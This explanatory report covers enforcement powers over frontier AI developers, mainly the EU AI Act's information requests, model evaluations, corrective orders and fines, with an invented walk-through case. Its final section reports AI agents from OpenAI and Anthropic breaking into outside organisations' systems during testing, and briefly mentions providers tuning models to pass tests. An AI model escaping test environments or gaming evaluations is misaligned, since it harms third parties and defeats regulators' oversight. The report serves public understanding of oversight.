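# Statutory enforcement powers over frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

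## What it means for a regulator to have power over an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, the European Union, China and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted rules that bind these companies, while the US federal government has relied mostly on older laws that apply to businesses in general. The European and American state laws require developers to write down how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, usually in a safety framework, and to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. These requirements are broadly similar, but the laws differ much more in what officials can do about a company that ignores them.

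A duty is something the company must do, while a power is something the regulator can do to check whether the company has done it or to respond if it has not.

The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. These models can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. In its guidelines that summer, the Commission (2025) told providers that the duties applied even though it could take no enforcement action until 2 August 2026. A company that released a new model in October 2025 without the technical documentation the Act requires would have been breaking the law, but the Commission could not have fined it until ten months later. During that year the Commission could already decide which models belonged in the Act's strictest class. It gained the powers to investigate,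 order corrective measures and fine only in August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

A regulator can also have power over an AI developer that has no AI-specific duties. For example, a consumer-protection agency can investigate an AI company for deceiving its customers even if no AI statute covers that company.

### The kinds of power

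The mildest power is to demand information. When a company writes its own report, it chooses what to include, but a regulator with this power can ask about what was left out. The AI Act lets the Commission formally request information. Under Article 91, in the Commission's consolidated text, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

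Inspection goes further than requesting documents, because a test can show whether the documents describe the model correctly. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can request access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The type of access matters a good deal, because testers with only an API see only how the model answers the questions they thought to ask.

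A corrective order is an instruction to change, restrict or withdraw a model or service. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. In practice this works as an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. If a developer has already published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it can take down its own copy but can do very little about copies that others have downloaded.

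A licensing requirement makes a company wait for officials to agree before it acts, whereas officials can issue a corrective order only after the company has acted and they have found a reason to intervene. Several proposals for international AI agreements include something like this advance permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight of them, distinguishes thresholds above which an activity is prohibited from thresholds above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Notification is weaker than either, because a provider that has to notify the AI Office of a powerful model can carry on training without waiting for a reply. China's filing and registration procedures come closer to advance permission.

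One way a regulator can take money from a developer is through an administrative fine, which it imposes by its own decision, subject to appeal. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a hearing before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

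A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a company to pay after a public authority sues. The American state laws use civil penalties, and the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, brings the suit. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the maximum penalty in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and in California at $1 million per violation. Illinois has the same maximums as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

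The European and American routes differ in the size of their penalties and in who has to go to court, which may matter as much. A Commission fine stands unless the company persuades judges to change it. Under the state laws, a company owes nothing until the attorney general wins a case or the company agrees to settle.

### Why the laws count computing power and revenue

Any law for frontier developers must define which companies it covers. Legislators are worried about what models can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts disagree about how to test it afterwards. The EU and the American states therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

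Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This classification brings extra duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the 10^26 figure, which *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called arbitrary.

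There are decent reasons for counting the operations used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, points out that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, might be able to check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly catches companies with the money to comply. Developers plan their training runs and allocate compute up front, as Recital 112 of the AI Act notes (in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), so the Act requires a provider to notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

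The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. For many large language models the Commission's guidelines accept this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

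6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the American one. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, the same model would not make its developer a frontier developer, however large the company's revenue. The developer would need to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 83 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

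The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. An error of that size doesn't change the result in this example, but it could affect the result for a smaller model. A model with 80 billion parameters and the same training text comes to 9.6 × 10^24, which is so close to the European threshold that an acceptable error could put the estimate on either side.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, training the 200-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 chips about eight weeks, which a company would have to plan.

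Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The Commission wants providers to include compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it has to count the compute used for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, and failed experiments that taught its staff something but contributed nothing directly to the model.

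Training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Erben and colleagues describe models that become more capable by using more compute while they answer a question, which a count of training operations largely misses. They also note that better algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of training. *Data-Centric AI Governance* pointed out in 2024 that some of the largest models then available could already assist harmful activities but fell below the American compute threshold, though not the EU's. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, which seems about right.

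Under the AI Act, a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold.

Similar compute thresholds can also have different legal consequences. The four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that give numbers would all prohibit training above some amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The EU and the American states use thresholds in the same range to decide which developers must write documents and report incidents.

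The American states add a second test, revenue. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue becomes a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as directing compliance towards the largest AI companies. Smaller developers in California have to produce a less demanding transparency report, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. New York at first defined its large developers by compute and later switched to California's revenue figure. Revenue is easy to establish because companies already keep accounts, but a young laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few paying customers could train a model as capable as anyone's and still have only the lighter duties. In the EU, turnover matters when the Commission sets a fine, but not in deciding whether a model counts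 as a systemic risk.

### Seven questions to ask of any regime

1. Who is covered? Besides compute and revenue, this includes geography. New York's act, for instance, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.
2. At which stage does the law apply: training, internal use or release? A developer can use a model inside the company for months before it sells access to anyone, and a law that begins at release does not reach those months.
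3. What information can the regulator demand, beyond what the company has to publish or report anyway?
4. Can the regulator inspect the model itself, and with what access?
5. Can anyone order the developer to change the model or stop offering it? If so, it matters whether officials can act on a suspected risk or have to wait for harm.
6. How much money is at stake? The useful comparison is with the size of the company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer right at the $500 million line and a far smaller share for the biggest companies, although violations can add up.
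7. Who decides, and who reviews the decision? The answer may be an agency, a court or a minister, and it affects how quickly anything can happen.

These questions matter for the scenarios that forecasters and planners use to think about how AI might develop. Scenarios often reduce enforcement to one word, such as "weak" or "strong". One word cannot describe the European Union in September 2025, when it imposed extensive duties on developers but could not fine them for another eleven months. It can also hide which power a scenario depends on. If the danger comes from a model that a company uses only internally, large fines for breaches after release will not help, and the answers to the second and fourth questions determine whether any official knows about the model in time. If a model already on sale has to come off the market within days, the fifth and seventh questions matter most.

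### When each regime took effect

- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures for generative AI services took effect.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed the executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act entered into force, to apply in stages, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) records.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began.
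- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 took effect.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers began.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, and so does Illinois's SB 315.

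## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so through the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained. A company that offers a model in all 27 member states therefore answers to one regulator, and a national authority worried about the model has to ask the Commission to act. The rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative in the Union whom the AI Office can deal with.

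### What providers have to do

Article 53 sets the duties of providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical documentation or give other companies this information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

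Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how far providers must reduce the risks.

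Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties, and those that don't must show this by other means. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies have the same duties under the Act as other providers.

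Signing the Code gives a provider limited legal protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and provides no presumption of conformity for them. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory broke the law, although it must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

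### Which models the duties cover, and from when

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives providers of models already on the market by that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. For example, a company that launched one model in May 2025 and its successor in October 2025 owed full documentation for the successor at launch, but has until August 2027 for the older model. This exception matters less with every new release, because developers tend to retire their models within a few years.

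The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The scope of this exemption came into dispute in 2026.

In the year before it could use its powers, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed with them how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these discussions "technical compliance dialogues".

### How a case starts

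Article 89 lets the AI Office take the actions it needs to monitor providers' compliance, including whether signatories follow the Code, without first suspecting a breach. It also gives downstream providers, companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain. A complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and give reasons. Downstream providers are well placed to notice thin documentation because they have to work with it, but they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. Researchers and members of the public can also write to the AI Office, but Article 89 gives them no formal right to complain.

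Warnings can also come from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must include a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The experts can include information they gathered on their own initiative, so they could test a public model themselves and send in the results. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. Before using its powers, it must inform the European AI Board, where each member state has a representative.

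The AI Office prefers to hold compliance dialogues with providers before using its formal powers. The European Commission called the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said that the Office would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026. The Office may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient. The dialogues may well produce answers faster than a legal demand would, because the provider has a reason to avoid formal action. But they are private, so if the Office has opened no cases, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is satisfied with the providers or just slow.

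A request for information under Article 91 is the first step that a provider cannot refuse. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the provider was already required to prepare, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. The Commission chooses the deadline for a reply, since the article sets no minimum or maximum. The European Commission's consolidated text allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent, but does not require it.

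### Testing the model

Under Article 92 in the European Commission's text, the AI Office can test a model for compliance only if its requests for information have not produced enough. It can test without requesting information first if it is investigating systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the Board in both cases. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fine for refusing.

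The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical procedures that the Act left open. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Act mentions access through APIs and source code. The implementing regulation adds access to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Its decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including for speed, so a provider could not delay the tests by answering only a few queries an hour.

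Each form of access helps answer a different question. Testers with an API can find out whether the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. If they have the weights, they can retrain a copy to stop refusing and see how much the model could help someone who stole it. Access to the hosting infrastructure might let them check whether the provider runs the security controls described in its documents.

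The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, because a provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model to pass them. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this power when the regulation was still a draft. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it argues that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and proposes controlled testing environments instead. The objection is fair, because an intruder would also be harder to notice while the logs were off. In the final text, the Commission can disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

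Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, use public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with these ties, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them.

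Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain appropriate security. A provider that thinks an expert is not independent can send the Commission its reasons. The Commission may end the appointment on those grounds only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert is not independent.

### Ordering changes to a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the European Commission's text adds no further condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

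The clause on compliance measures covers only Articles 53 and 54, which leaves a gap. If the provider of a systemic-risk model never carries out the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, the Commission can fine the provider, but on its face the clause does not let the Commission order the assessment. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or else go straight to restricting the model. On paper, the harshest measure therefore has the fewest conditions. In practice, the Commission would have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law, and would struggle to defend a recall if a filter would have dealt with the danger.

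The Commission can request a measure without showing that the provider was at fault. A company that did everything it reasonably could and still released a dangerous model might have to withdraw it but not pay a fine.

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can try to avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the provider some say over the remedy and lets the Commission secure one without having to prove a breach. If the provider then breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed.

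Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that EU product law already gives other businesses in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally has at least ten working days to comment before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

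The implementing regulation also allows interim measures, which were the most contested part of the draft. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

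CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power to impose interim measures on models, arguing that the AI Act allows such measures only for AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law does not contain. The Commission kept the power. It could argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only describes how it will do so in an emergency. But the Act asked the Commission to write rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an emergency sales ban does not clearly fit either category. Article 101 also allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures under the regulation. If an interim measure blocked a product launch, the provider would have good reason to challenge it in court.

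CCIA Europe also complained that the provision gives providers no right to a hearing. This complaint looks weaker, because Article 94 of the Act should still entitle the provider to a hearing soon after an urgent measure.

### From formal proceedings to a fine

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can use its other powers before that, so a provider may have answered several requests and opened its model to testers by the time proceedings begin.

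Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that broke the relevant rules of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or did not comply with a measure under Article 93. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that gave a wrong answer despite taking reasonable care would have a defence, but one that never checked its answer probably would not.

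When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the seriousness, type and duration of the breach. The ceiling never falls below €15 million, so small companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for each day a company fails to comply, but only in the sentence on how to set amounts. It does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. A rich company that refused to hand over its weights would therefore face a fine with a known maximum, and it might decide that its secrets were worth more.

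The preliminary findings set out what the Commission thinks the provider did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for an extension if it gives good reasons. The reply is limited to 50 pages of no more than 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can also get access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider receive the rest of the file unredacted, but they cannot share its contents with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact documents even from these advisers. Neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal papers.

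If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a decision. It has to hear the complainant first if a downstream provider's complaint led to the case.

If the Commission fines a provider, the provider can appeal to the EU courts, which can raise or lower the amount. If a provider challenges an order for access or a restriction on a model, the courts can annul the decision but cannot replace it with their own. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a provider that wants to keep selling a restricted model during the case has to ask the court for a suspension.

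The Commission has no deadline for finishing an investigation, but it must impose any fine within five years of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, within five years of its end. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. In most cases the power to fine ends after ten years at the latest, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

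The regulation does not specify whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began and ended between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A provider that failed to write its documentation in 2025 and still lacked it in September 2026 is more exposed to a fine, because its breach continued after the enforcement powers began.

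### What the industry asked for and what it got

The Commission published its draft implementing regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft already contained the broad access powers, the interim measures, the 50-page limit and a minimum of 14 days for the provider's reply. The table compares the main requests in CCIA Europe's response with the text the Commission adopted on 20 July.

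| Issue | What CCIA Europe asked for | What the final text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with possible extensions |
| Length of the answer | A way to waive the 50-page limit | 50 pages, with no waiver |
| Interim measures | Deletion, or at least a hearing and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk | The power remains, without either addition |
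| Depth of access | APIs as the preferred method, with model access as a last resort | No order of preference, but access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
| Logging | No power to disable it | The power remains, as far as the evaluation needs it |
| Independent experts | A formal right to object, and no direct appointments from the scientific panel | Providers can submit reasoned observations; direct appointments remain |
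| Reopening closed cases | Only for significant new evidence | Several grounds, in a list that is not exhaustive |
| Time limit for fines | Investigative steps should pause the clock | Investigative steps restart the clock |

The companies gained a week to prepare their defence and a way to challenge experts. The Commission kept nearly all of the powers that worried them most, including access to weights and interim measures. CCIA Europe's objection to appointing panel members still has some merit, because the panel can issue an alert about a model and the Commission can then pay members of the same panel to assess whether the alert was justified.

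### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which has applied since 27 July 2026, did not change the powers over models in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101. Its changes for the AI Office concern AI systems, which are the products people use. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model.

The Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, such as AI in critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

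The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if a company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether it is necessary. The Office can order a company to preserve its data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, whereas Article 101 requires the Commission only to inform the Board about fines on model providers.

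The largest developers sell chatbots built on their own models, so they face both sets of powers. An inspection concerning a chatbot could turn up documents about the model inside it. The Omnibus restricts the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the duties on models. The Office could therefore argue that it may use the documents in a case about the model, though the developer would very likely contest this.

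The new powers are of limited use for now because the Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the Office will mostly enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its rules on labelling AI-generated content. The Omnibus provides for the Office to have "adequate resources" but does not specify a budget or staff number.

### One case from start to finish

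Larkfield is an invented Canadian developer with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion. In September 2026 it releases a 200-billion-parameter model in the EU. The model's training compute of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP puts it in the systemic-risk class. The law sets few deadlines for the Commission, so most of the dates in this case are invented too.

In October, a German firm that builds customer-service software on the model complains that Larkfield's documentation leaves out known failures. The scientific panel then sends an alert because some of its members got the model to give detailed help with attacks on power stations. The AI Office informs the Board and invites Larkfield to a dialogue, which resolves nothing.

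In January 2027 the Commission requests Larkfield's records of its cybersecurity tests and gives it three weeks to respond. Larkfield sends a summary but omits one internal test, in which the model planned most of an attack. The AI Office finds the summary insufficiently detailed and consults the Board. In March the Commission adopts a decision that requests access to the weights and to a version of the model without its refusal training. Larkfield objects to one of the three experts because she worked for a competitor six months earlier, and the Commission decides to replace her.

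The experts finish in June and report that the model could help a moderately skilled attacker. They have also come across the missing test. The Commission can now request mitigation because it has a serious and substantiated concern. After giving Larkfield ten working days to comment, it requests stronger filters and identity checks for some customers. Larkfield complies in July. If Larkfield had offered the same steps during a structured dialogue, the Commission could have made them binding instead.

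The filters deal with the risk, but Larkfield still gave an incomplete answer in January. In September the Commission opens proceedings. In December it sends preliminary findings that Larkfield supplied incomplete information and failed to assess a systemic risk properly. Larkfield's outside lawyers read the file, and the company has 21 days to reply. Larkfield claims that an employee overlooked the missing test. This might persuade the Commission that the company did not act intentionally, but sending test records to a regulator without anyone checking them is arguably negligent.

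Larkfield's maximum fine is 3% of €4 billion, or €120 million. The Commission takes into account that Larkfield signed the Code and complied with the mitigation request, and in April 2028 it fines the company €30 million. Larkfield appeals, knowing that the Court could cancel the fine or double it.

The filters come ten months after the release and the fine after 19 months, when Larkfield may already have replaced the model. The Commission could have acted as early as October 2026. Under Article 93, it could have requested a restriction on the model without evaluating it first, if it could show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, although Larkfield would normally have had ten working days to comment. It could also have ordered interim measures, which require a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk. The panel's alert gave it evidence of the risk, and the German firm's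 complaint might have been enough to show the infringement.

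## The first use of the European powers: OpenAI and Anthropic

In the first four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of them, the request for information. It wrote to dozens of AI companies in August 2026, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed.

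### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models should have stayed in a simulated environment, but Anthropic's testing partner had misconfigured the tests, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

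Officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally", which it could not do until its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". Researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those organisations, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

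Until August 2026, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that earlier that year OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that under the new powers, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August.

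### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman had confirmed by 26 August that the requests had gone out (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so the date of 29 August given in an article on the legal-news site Mondaq is too late. That date probably comes from Virkkunen's announcement of the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission then discussed them publicly on 1 September (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

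One set of requests, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's compliance dialogues. The Office asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Authors and publishers can use the summaries to find out whether a company may have trained on their work. These companies were an easy place to start because anyone can check whether a summary exists, and a company that has not published one has little basis for disputing the omission.

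The other set went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside testing and monitoring. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and hardware it runs on. The Commission also asked what access developers give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

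The Commission did not send the security questions to every advanced developer. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, which is consistent with its stated preference for trying dialogue first. The Commission did not publish the names or number of companies it asked about security. Some press reports give a figure of "more than 30" for the security and copyright requests combined, but Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply it to the copyright requests.

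In an interview published on 9 October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She may have meant the August requests or newer ones about the summer's incidents. Two days later, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

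The AI Office was also preparing other ways to gather information. Mätzler reports that it opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Whistleblowers could matter a good deal, because a company's own staff may be the only people who know that a test went wrong. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and it was discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

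### What a "simple" request obliges a provider to do

The AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", which in EU procedure usually means that the recipient need not reply. The Office can send such requests about AI systems, as opposed to models. Mondaq explains that a company has no duty to answer one, but risks a fine if it answers incorrectly. If the Office makes the request by formal decision instead, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

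Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. In the European Commission's text, the provider "shall supply the information requested" and risks a fine if it does not. A model provider that received a "simple" request in August therefore had to answer it completely and by the deadline.

Since a fine requires intent or negligence, a provider that ignored the letter might still claim that the word "simple" in the title misled it. This would be a poor defence, because the letter has to mention the fines for a bad answer, but the AI Office could easily avoid the argument by changing the title.

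### The questions about the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin relayed it, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg also dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October.

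The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A spokesperson described these questions to the news site Rapporteur, whose report appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The first question suggests that the Commission did not assume it had heard about every incident, and it had reason to be careful. In her speech on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

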